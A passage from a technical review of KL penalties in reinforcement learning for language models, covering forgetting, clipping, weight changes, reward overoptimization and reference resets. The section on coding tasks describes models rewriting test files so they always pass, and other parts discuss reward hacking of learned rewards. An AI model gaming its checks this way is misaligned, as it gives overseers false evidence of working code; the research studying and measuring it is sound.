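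This experiment changed the source of the data directly, but the fixed examples differed from the policy's samples in two ways, because they were chosen in advance and other models had written them. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) separated the two differences by including a method called Self-SFT, which trains on correct responses that the starting model wrote itself. The experiments trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), MMLU or Countdown. Self-SFT still caused much more forgetting than GRPO at a similar gain on the target task. SFT caused little or no forgetting when new responses were sampled from the current model at the start of each epoch. Refreshing the samples during training can therefore reduce forgetting, even if it isn't done at every step.

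Chen and colleagues also tested GRPO without the KL penalty. With β = 0, it had about the same balance of gains and forgetting as with β = 0.05, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. A plain policy gradient without GRPO's advantage estimate also caused little forgetting in most cases. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU, for example, its average accuracy on other tasks fell by 38.5 points with SFT but rose slightly with either RL method.

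Self-SFT's failure is surprising because its training data come from the filtered model, the fully accurate policy closest to the reference. A model that fitted this distribution exactly would move as little as possible. But Self-SFT had at most five responses per prompt and trained on each twice, so the model could lower its loss by making the exact wording of those responses more likely. RL creates less pressure to do this, because GRPO's reward term drops out for any prompt that the whole group answers correctly. This explanation follows from the two loss functions, but Chen and colleagues don't test it directly.

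### Does RL find the nearest solution?

Shenfeld and colleagues make the stronger claim that when many policies would solve a new task equally well, RL tends to settle on one with a small KL from the starting model. They call this RL's Razor. Their proof treats training with a binary reward as repeatedly discarding the policy's wrong responses and fitting the policy to the rest. For certain families of distributions, this process converges to the fully accurate policy with the smallest KL(π‖π_ref). They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally belong to such a family.

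The proof also assumes that each fit is nearly exact. Real training takes a small gradient step and then samples again, so it can miss the minimum KL. In the earlier example with algebra, geometry and a rare shortcut, ordinary gradient ascent raised algebra's share of correct responses from 75% to 97.5%. A fully accurate policy with those shares has a KL of 1.81 nats from the reference, compared with a minimum of 1.61. This is still much closer to the minimum than SFT on examples that all use the shortcut, which would lead to a KL of 6.91.

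The nearest solution can still be far away, and the reward may keep pushing the policy further. The GPT-2 model that ended up repeating "easily" had also trained on its own samples without a penalty. The sentiment classifier kept scoring more extreme text higher, so each time the best samples were reinforced, the policy moved a little further. A reliable checker stops rewarding change once every answer is right. On-policy sampling therefore restrains the policy more with a checker than with a learned reward.

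Chen and colleagues found another exception in a simulation that used one bell curve for the model's old knowledge and another for the new task. When the policy could move the second curve without moving the first, minimizing the reverse KL, as RL does, left the old knowledge nearly intact. When the policy had only one curve to represent both, RL lost more of the overlap with the old knowledge than SFT did (0.70 compared with 0.64). RL also began to forget when the new task lay far from where the policy started. RL's resistance to forgetting thus depends on whether the policy can change one behavior without disturbing others.

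### Does staying close prevent forgetting?

On-policy training could keep the policy near its starting point and reduce forgetting without the first effect causing the second. To study the link, Shenfeld and colleagues took a small image classifier trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any label with the right parity counted as correct, so many different output distributions were equally accurate. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

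Across about 500 runs per training method, including intermediate checkpoints, a quadratic function of the forward KL on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse KL explained 93%, and the measures of weight change explained at most 58%. On the language models, the fit with the forward KL was weaker, at 71%.

These fits are correlations, but the team also changed the target distribution directly, by running SFT on labels drawn from the fully accurate distribution closest to the original classifier. The resulting models forgot even less than those trained with RL, so in this setting the distribution the model learns matters more than the training algorithm. The Self-SFT results suggest that such a distribution is much harder for a language model to match than for a three-layer classifier with ten labels.

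Chen and colleagues found a looser relationship in language models. The table gives their estimates of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), and the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points. Ordinary SFT used responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Model and target task | Self-SFT: KL | Self-SFT: fall | SFT: KL | SFT: fall | GRPO: KL | GRPO: fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
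| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1254.7 | 24.2 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

GRPO has the smallest KL and the least forgetting in every row. But in four of the six rows, the SFT method with the smaller KL caused more forgetting. Comparisons across rows are even less reliable. Llama showed no forgetting after GRPO training on Countdown, with a KL of 70.6, while Qwen lost 14 points after Self-SFT on MMLU, with a KL of 3.0. The overall correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. Some of the scatter comes from estimating each KL on only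 100 examples, and some from differences in prompts and response lengths across tasks.

The GRPO figures come from runs with β = 0.05, so they don't show how far a policy drifts without a penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this drift in their penalty-free runs but published the results as curves without numerical values. The curves show that RL moved the policy less than SFT did at equal accuracy. They can't be compared directly with the divergence in longer reasoning runs, which *Magistral* describes as substantial.

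### Clipping and small steps

Most penalty-free recipes keep PPO-style clipping around the old policy. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, note that when steps are small, clipping at 1 ± ε still limits the KL of a single step to the order of ε², even with β at zero. This does not bound the total KL over a run. They also report that the change in KL stayed bounded during a DAPO run.

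Suppose a token has two equally likely options. With ε = 0.2, clipping stops updates from raising one option's probability once it reaches 0.6, where the KL from the old policy is 0.020 nats, or about ½ε². A change of this size at each of 1,000 tokens would add up to 20 nats from one batch, and clipping allows another such change in the next batch.

Steps in real training are usually much smaller because the learning rate is low. Their combined effect depends on their directions, since for small changes the KL grows with the square of the distance moved. Suppose each of 1,000 steps has a KL of 10⁻⁷ nats at this token. If the steps point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the expected total KL is about 0.0001 nats. If they all point the same way, the policy moves 1,000 times as far as in one step, so the quadratic formula gives a KL a million times as large, or 0.1 nats. The exact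 figure for the two-option token is 0.091 nats, with the probability rising from 0.50 to 0.71. Over 1,000 such tokens, the total is 91 nats.

Small steps slow the policy's drift, but if the reward keeps favoring the same direction, the policy can still end up far from where it started. A restraint that seems adequate after 200 steps may therefore be inadequate after 3,000.

Clipping can't have restrained several of the policies described so far, because it never took effect in their training. Hu and colleagues trained Open-Reasoner-Zero with one update per batch, so the current and old policies were identical whenever the program computed a gradient, and there was nothing to clip. Chen and colleagues also updated immediately after sampling, so clipping can't explain why their GRPO models forgot little. DAPO makes 16 updates per batch, which gives the policy time to move far enough for clipping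 to take effect, but raising the upper clipping limit was one of the changes that accompanied higher accuracy.

The evidence for the effect of step size is better. When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate for Self-SFT from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, the model forgot less, but it also learned the target task less well, even when they trained it for ten epochs instead of two. On-policy data largely avoided this trade-off.

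### Where the weights change

RL might also preserve existing abilities by leaving most of the network's weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared published models before and after training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged after RL, but only 6% to 15% after SFT. The KL penalty had almost no effect on this share. In the paper's own GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

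The data made a much larger difference. SFT on a model's own correct responses left about 90% of the weights unchanged. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, left only about 7% unchanged when the examples were unlike the model's own output. These comparisons again suggest that training on data similar to the model's own output, rather than the penalty, keeps most weights unchanged, although some of the published models compared also differ in other ways.

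The sparsity of the weight updates probably doesn't restrain the policy, because much of it comes from rounding. Most teams store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds away changes smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in 32-bit precision instead, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues removed most of the sparsity by raising the learning rate.

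The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on what qualifies as a change. For DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a math model trained with GRPO, Zhu and colleagues counted only identical stored values as unchanged and found 53.8% of weights unchanged. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, ignored differences below 0.00001 and found 77.4%. They also report that the unchanged share fell as PPO training continued. Even if only 30% of a 7-billion-parameter model's weights change, that is 2.1 billion weights, enough to alter its behavior completely.

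Zhu and colleagues argue instead that the direction of the weight changes matters more than their number. A weight matrix's principal directions are the combinations of inputs it amplifies most. In the models they examined, RL barely altered these directions, while SFT rotated them noticeably. Their own training runs used DAPO without a KL penalty, so the penalty can't have caused the pattern in those runs. They attribute it to small policy changes and the structure of the pretrained network, which together steer RL toward weights with less influence on existing behavior.

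They tested this account with three interventions. In the first, they rotated or reordered parts of two layers in Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's output. In those layers, the locations of the updates then overlapped with those from an ordinary run no more than expected by chance, while the overlap stayed high in the other layers. They take this as strong causal evidence that the pretrained structure steers the updates. However, reordering a layer moves its weights to new positions, so a comparison by position would find less overlap even if RL changed the same functional parts.

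The second intervention restricted training to selected weights. When training updated only low-magnitude and non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, the model closely followed ordinary RL in both accuracy and KL from the starting model. When training updated only principal weights, the model learned poorly and its KL rose more slowly. The KL should have risen faster if ordinary RL stays close to the starting model by avoiding the principal weights. The experiment shows which weights RL needs to learn, but it doesn't show that their location limits the policy's drift.

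The third intervention is the best evidence that the location of updates affects stability. LoRA trains small added matrices instead of the full network, and its variant PiSSA starts those matrices along the principal directions. In penalty-free runs at higher learning rates, PiSSA training often broke down early, while standard LoRA was more stable. But PiSSA's matrices also start out large, so the same learning rate may change the network more. Comparing the two at equal KL per step would separate the effect of the updates' direction from the effect of their size.

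In a study of merged models, Wu and colleagues compared pairs of RL models trained separately from the same starting model and found that their weight changes were almost perpendicular. In five other runs, Zhu and colleagues found that the locations of the changes overlapped more than chance would produce, about 0.58 against 0.43 in one part of the network. Separate runs may therefore change many of the same weights in unrelated directions.

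Very different weights can produce similar responses, so this doesn't refute RL's Razor, but it does show that small, sparse changes aren't always harmless. When Wu and colleagues used standard methods to merge two 7-billion-parameter RL models that each worked well alone, accuracy on grade-school math problems fell below the average of the two originals. Merging two SFT models with the same methods improved accuracy.

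### Mismatch between training code and inference engine

Some breakdowns that appear when a team removes the penalty may come from a mismatch between the inference engine's probabilities and the training code's, and not from the lack of a reference policy. If the engine gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the training code gives it 0.05, the token appears in the samples only a fifth as often as the training code assumes.

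The usual correction multiplies the token's gradient by the ratio of the two probabilities, here 5, which restores its average contribution. Large ratios make the gradient noisy, so many programs cap them. A cap of 2 would leave this token with 40% of its proper contribution, but would also stop a few rare tokens from dominating an update. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a calibrated correction that limits this noise but introduces some bias.

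According to the same paper, the mismatch is particularly severe in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and can make their training collapse. A tiny numerical difference can make the two programs select different experts, after which their probabilities may differ a lot. The mismatch also grows with response length. If the two log-probabilities for each token differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, the total difference over a 10,000-token response has a standard deviation of 1. The two programs' probabilities for the whole response would then commonly differ by a factor of 2.7 or more.

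A KL penalty could hide such a problem without fixing it. If the mismatch biases many updates in the same direction, their effects accumulate, as in the calculation for aligned steps. The penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference, which could keep this drift from growing until the penalty is removed. The asynchronous runs that a penalty stabilized are consistent with this explanation, but their responses also came from older versions of the policy, which may have mattered more than the mismatch.

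*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) presents VeXact, a system that eliminates the mismatch by generating responses with the same model code and numerical routines as the training program. Researchers can then test whether the mismatch causes collapse by training a model with and without it while keeping everything else fixed. The paper uses this setup to study how mismatch leads to collapse and to evaluate two remedies, capping the ratios and rejecting some samples.

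To test whether the KL penalty had been hiding these failures, a team would need to run both versions with β at zero and with a small positive β. If the penalty prevented collapse only when the mismatch was present, correcting the probabilities would fix the problem more directly than restoring the penalty.

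## What the penalty does where it is kept

Developers who keep a KL penalty hope it will stop the policy from exploiting a learned reward, stabilize long runs, preserve variety or keep the text readable. The evidence is best for learned rewards, where researchers have measured true quality as the policy moves away from its starting point.

### Exploiting a learned reward

Having people judge the true quality of every response during training would take too many labelers, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. Finally, they used PPO to train GPT-3 models against a proxy while tracking the gold model's score.

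The gold reward rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL from the starting model, the curve

gold reward = d(a − b log d)

fits the results well, with constants a and b that depend on the proxy. The formula puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The gold reward returns to its starting value when d is e times larger, which is 7.4 times the KL. A run that peaks at 10 nats would thus have lost all its gains by 74 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

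Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would. At a given KL, it raised the proxy reward without measurably improving the gold reward. The higher proxy reward fits the theory, because the optimum of the penalized objective has the highest average proxy reward of any policy at its KL, though not necessarily the highest true quality.

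The penalty can still prevent overoptimization if the policy settles before the gold reward peaks. In these experiments, the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. If the proxy reward equals sd for some constant s, the penalized objective sd − βd² is largest at d = s/(2β), so halving β quadruples the KL at which the policy settles. The table combines this result with the fitted curve, and its best β is the one that makes the policy settle at the gold reward's peak.

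| β, relative to the best value | KL, relative to the peak | Gold reward gained, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/16 | 60% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 61% |
| 1/4 | 16 | −155% |

Setting β too high wastes part of the possible gain, but setting it far too low leaves the model worse than before RL. Finding the best value, like early stopping, requires some measure of true quality.

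Gao and colleagues warn that their result on the penalty could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They tested it with only one policy size and one reward model size. They also couldn't explain why PPO's built-in restraint on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

DeepSeek also limited how long it trained against learned rewards. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the second RL stage lasted 1,700 steps but used preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The first stage used β = 0.001, and the second kept most of the first stage's settings. If it kept β, the team didn't consider the KL penalty enough to prevent reward hacking.

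A tight limit on KL may also affect which flaws the policy exploits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that models with a small KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. If a reward model gives long answers higher scores, making every answer longer may raise the score with less KL than most other changes would need.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested a replacement for the penalty. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks in the learned reward, where small changes to a response greatly change its score. If true quality varies gradually, two similar responses with very different scores can't both be scored correctly. Their method therefore subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient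 from the objective, which favors policies whose reward barely changes when the parameters shift slightly. It needs a second gradient calculation per update but no reference model.

In one of the paper's runs, a small Qwen model was trained on grade-school math, with a larger Qwen model that could see the correct answers as the judge. The gradient grew just as the policy began to exploit the judge's errors, and true accuracy collapsed. Regularizing the gradient prevented this. The paper reports that the method also beat a KL penalty, both with learned reward models and with rule-based math rewards. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions, though, and doesn't rule out exploits in flat regions, which might include exploits that work regardless of how the policy words them.

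### From a fixed anchor to a speed limit

With a fixed reference, the penalty grows as the policy moves away, until it balances the gain in reward. A reference reset replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy, which returns the KL and its gradient to zero or near zero and lets the policy move further. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves between resets, but no longer limits how far it moves over the whole run.

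Suppose training reaches the optimum before every reset of the reference. The first interval gives π₁ ∝ π_ref exp(R/β). The second uses π₁ as the reference and gives π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(R/β) ∝ π_ref exp(2R/β). After k intervals, the policy equals the optimum for the original reference with coefficient β/k. The next table shows the effect on a problem that the original model solves 20% of the time, with β = 1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

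| Interval | Success rate at its end | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 83% | 0.08 | 0.93 |

The KL in the training log stays near 0.1 while the distance from the original model keeps growing, so a team that wants to monitor total drift has to keep the original model and measure against it separately.

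Resets and a smaller β share an optimum, so in theory resets offer no advantage. However, Ackermann and colleagues found that resets led to flatter regions where the learned reward was more accurate, and improved results on a summarization task. Any advantage must therefore come from the path that training takes or from stopping short of the optimum.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with β = 0.001, resetting the reference to the latest policy every 400 steps. Each round of generation supplied 16 updates, so each reference lasted 25 rounds. If training had converged in all 26 intervals, the final policy would have matched one trained to convergence against the original reference with β of about 0.00004. *DeepSeek-R1* presents the resets as a way to balance stability with room to explore, since a policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps.

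The first RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 itself used the same β and schedule, with an unusually loose clipping limit of ε = 10. With this limit, clipping doesn't affect a token's gradient until the token's probability has risen to 11 times its value under the old policy. Clipping can have restrained very few updates, so the penalty toward a recent snapshot may have helped limit how far the policy moved, as clipping does elsewhere.

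### Long runs with a small penalty

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during its run, so accuracy can keep improving for a long time with β = 0.001 and resets. In the Skywork ablation, the same coefficient pulled the policy back to its reference, and accuracy then improved little. Resets could explain the difference, but the two projects also trained very different models.

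NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) combines resets with a coefficient ten times smaller, β = 0.0001. NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with 16 responses per prompt for most of training. The training took about 16,000 GPU hours. NVIDIA reports average gains of about 15% in mathematics, 14% in coding and 55% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on logic puzzles came from fixing the answer format, since the starting model put its puzzle answers in the wrong kind of tag.

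NVIDIA argues that the case for dropping the penalty often applies to base models, which must move a long way to learn long chains of thought. Its own starting model could already write them, so staying near that model did less harm. This argument doesn't explain why Skywork, which also started from a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, did better without a penalty. NVIDIA's smaller β and its resets are a more likely explanation for the different results, though neither team tested the other's settings.

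The NVIDIA team reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. In the clearest example, extending the first run caused a sharp drop in scores on programming problems, but the scores rose again after the team reset and continued with the same settings. However, each "hard reset" also cleared the optimizer's state (the running averages of past gradients that scale each update), which could have restored progress by itself. Some later resets also coincided with other changes, such as doubling the number of responses per prompt. Resetting only the reference in one run and only the optimizer in another would show which one matters.

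These results don't show that a small penalty prevents instability. The drop on programming problems happened with the penalty in place, and in other cases the KL rose suddenly while scores stalled. The report has no equally long run with β = 0, and Skywork's run of 2,700 steps kept improving without a penalty.

Liu and colleagues cite another recipe, ProRL, as evidence that the KL loss helps prevent overfitting and keeps long training stable. ProRL also resets its reference periodically. Liu and colleagues say it uses k2 in the loss, but *Scaling Up RL* gives the formula for k3. The evidence for a stabilizing effect is stronger in asynchronous training, where runs with and without a working penalty differed clearly. Even there, *A Comedy of Estimators* cites earlier work in which regular resets closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

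### Entropy and variety

Entropy measures how random the policy's token choices are. *Scaling Up RL* compares entropy across four versions of GRPO. Without a KL penalty or another way to preserve it, entropy fell sharply early in training and stayed low. Adding a penalty with β = 0.0001 slowed the decline, as did raising the upper clipping limit or adding an entropy bonus that switched on when entropy fell below a target. The final recipe combined the penalty with the higher clipping limit.

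It is surprising that such a small coefficient had a visible effect. At the optimum for k3 in the loss, π = βπ_ref/(c − R), an option loses most of its probability if its expected reward is lower than the best alternative's by much more than β. With β = 0.0001, the penalty can therefore keep several options probable only where the choice between them barely affects the reward. A long response contains many such choices, such as between "so" and "therefore", and random updates can push the policy toward one option even when the reward favors neither. The penalty may have preserved entropy mostly in these choices.

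Higher entropy doesn't always help. In the same project, a tighter lower clipping limit raised entropy but lowered scores. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, measures useful variety more directly. Suppose one policy always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass@8 is 50% for the first policy and 99.6% for the second. The first policy could still have higher entropy if it varied its wording more.

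*Scaling Up RL* doesn't report pass@k for its entropy comparison, and *AGPO*, whose method differs from GRPO, found no pass@k benefit from a small penalty. Together, the two results suggest that a small penalty slows the loss of randomness, but they don't suggest that it helps a model solve a wider range of problems.

The forward KL could protect variety more strongly than the reverse KL, but it requires samples from the reference model. A team could generate these once, before RL, and train the model to predict them alongside the RL objective. InstructGPT's extra term is similar but uses general text instead of reference responses.

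Using k3 in the loss takes less compute but approximates the forward KL penalty less faithfully. Either way, the penalty can slow the disappearance of a common method during training, but its optimum doesn't make a rare method more common relative to the others.

### Relaxing the penalty where the model is unsure

If a response depends on a few decisions, a uniform penalty may restrain the tokens that need to change. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied this in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* with an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that learned to add numbers by writing out each step. They first trained it on numbers of up to N digits, then used RL on slightly longer ones.

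Many of the model's errors came at the steps that handled the extra digits, where it tended to treat the number as shorter than it was. Vassoyan and colleagues call the tokens at these points critical. A wrong choice there always made the answer wrong. The pretrained model was also less certain about critical tokens than about others, by 0.33 for N = 3 and 0.13 for N = 7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their modified penalty multiplies each token's log-ratio by a power of the reference's certainty:

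Jₜ^m log(π/π_ref), with Jₜ = 1 − Hₜ/H_max,

where Hₜ is the entropy of the reference's next-token distribution and H_max is the highest possible entropy. Suppose the vocabulary has 16 characters and the reference hesitates equally between two of them. Then J is 0.75, and an exponent of m = 10 cuts the penalty to about 6% of its usual strength. For a token with J = 0.99, about 90% of the penalty remains.

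The team tested the method on a model pretrained on addition with up to seven digits, then trained with RL on eight-digit addition. The method clearly outperformed the standard penalty. The probability of a correct choice at two critical tokens rose and stayed high, whereas under the standard penalty it often fell back to its initial level. The advantage held over a wide range of exponents. So in this experiment, the standard penalty slowed learning where the model most needed to change.

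The comparison was with a standard penalty, not with β = 0, so it doesn't show that a selective penalty is better than none. The method would also need new settings for a large model. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a reference split evenly between two tokens gives J = 0.94, and it takes an exponent of about 50 to cut the penalty to 5% of its full strength. Two further problems are harder to fix by tuning. If the reference is confidently wrong, the penalty stays at full strength, as Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge. And if the reference is undecided between algebra and geometry, the penalty relaxes at that choice and no longer protects variety of method.

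### Gaming tests in coding tasks

Coding rewards often come from running tests, which a policy may be able to manipulate. *Countdown-Code* (2026) is a testbed for studying this. The model is given Countdown puzzles and writes its answer in one file, but it also has access to the file that tests the answer. It can earn the training reward by solving the puzzle or by changing the test so that it always passes. A separate check, hidden during training, applies the original rules, so researchers can count how often the model earns a reward for a wrong answer.

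Theory suggests that the usual coefficients are too small to prevent such exploits. Suppose the reference model rewrites the test once in a million responses and never solves the problem honestly. At the usual coefficients, the penalty for always rewriting the test is far smaller than the reward for passing it. β would have to exceed about 0.07 for the optimal policy to use the exploit less than half the time. A penalty that strong would suppress an equally rare honest solution just as much.

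The penalty may delay the exploit slightly. When an exploit has become 1,000 times as likely as it is under the reference, k1 in the reward at β = 0.01 lowers its advantage by 0.07. With k3 in the loss, the pull on a token whose probability has risen is at most β, or 0.01.

The reference may also have learned the exploit already. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which uses Countdown-Code, 10% of the demonstrations contain reward hacking. Suppose training on such examples gave a reference that cheats in 10% of its responses and solves the problem in 20%. At a small β, the optimal policy would keep that one-to-two ratio and cheat a third of the time. The paper's method, VARL, combines demonstrations with the verifiable reward. It came close to the accuracy of training on the true reward, with very little cheating, but according to the paper it may not always prevent reward hacking.

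These comparisons are between training methods, so they don't show how cheating changes with β. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes coding runs with β = 0 and β = 0.01, but the two sets started from different models and sampled different numbers of responses. Comparing their rates of cheating would therefore reveal little about the penalty. A direct test would train one model on Countdown-Code at several values of β and report both rewards at each step, to show whether the penalty prevents cheating or only delays it.

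### Readable reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and regular resets of the reference model, but it still sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and its text was often hard to read. Mistral saw similar language mixing without a KL penalty, though R1-Zero's penalty may have made the problem milder.

The resets probably weakened the protection. In the earlier 1,000-token example, garbled language added 500 nats, which lowered the reward by 0.5 at β = 0.001. If the same change develops evenly over 25 reset intervals, each covers 1/25 of the distance. For small changes, KL grows with the square of distance, so the KL within an interval is about 500/25² = 0.8 nats, and the penalty is less than 0.001. After each reset, the penalty also pulls the policy toward the latest mixture of languages instead of the original text.

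Both companies dealt with language mixing by rewarding consistent language. DeepSeek's reward was the share of words in the target language, and adding it slightly lowered performance. In the second RL stage, DeepSeek also reduced the sampling temperature to 0.7 because higher values led to incoherent text.

*Right in the Right Way* reports that strengthening the KL penalty made the output more similar to human text but limited the gains in reward, while removing the penalty had the opposite effect. A clear explanation can differ from what people usually write, so similarity to human text isn't a measure of readability. To measure readability, researchers would need to ask people to follow reasoning from runs with different values of β but matched accuracy.
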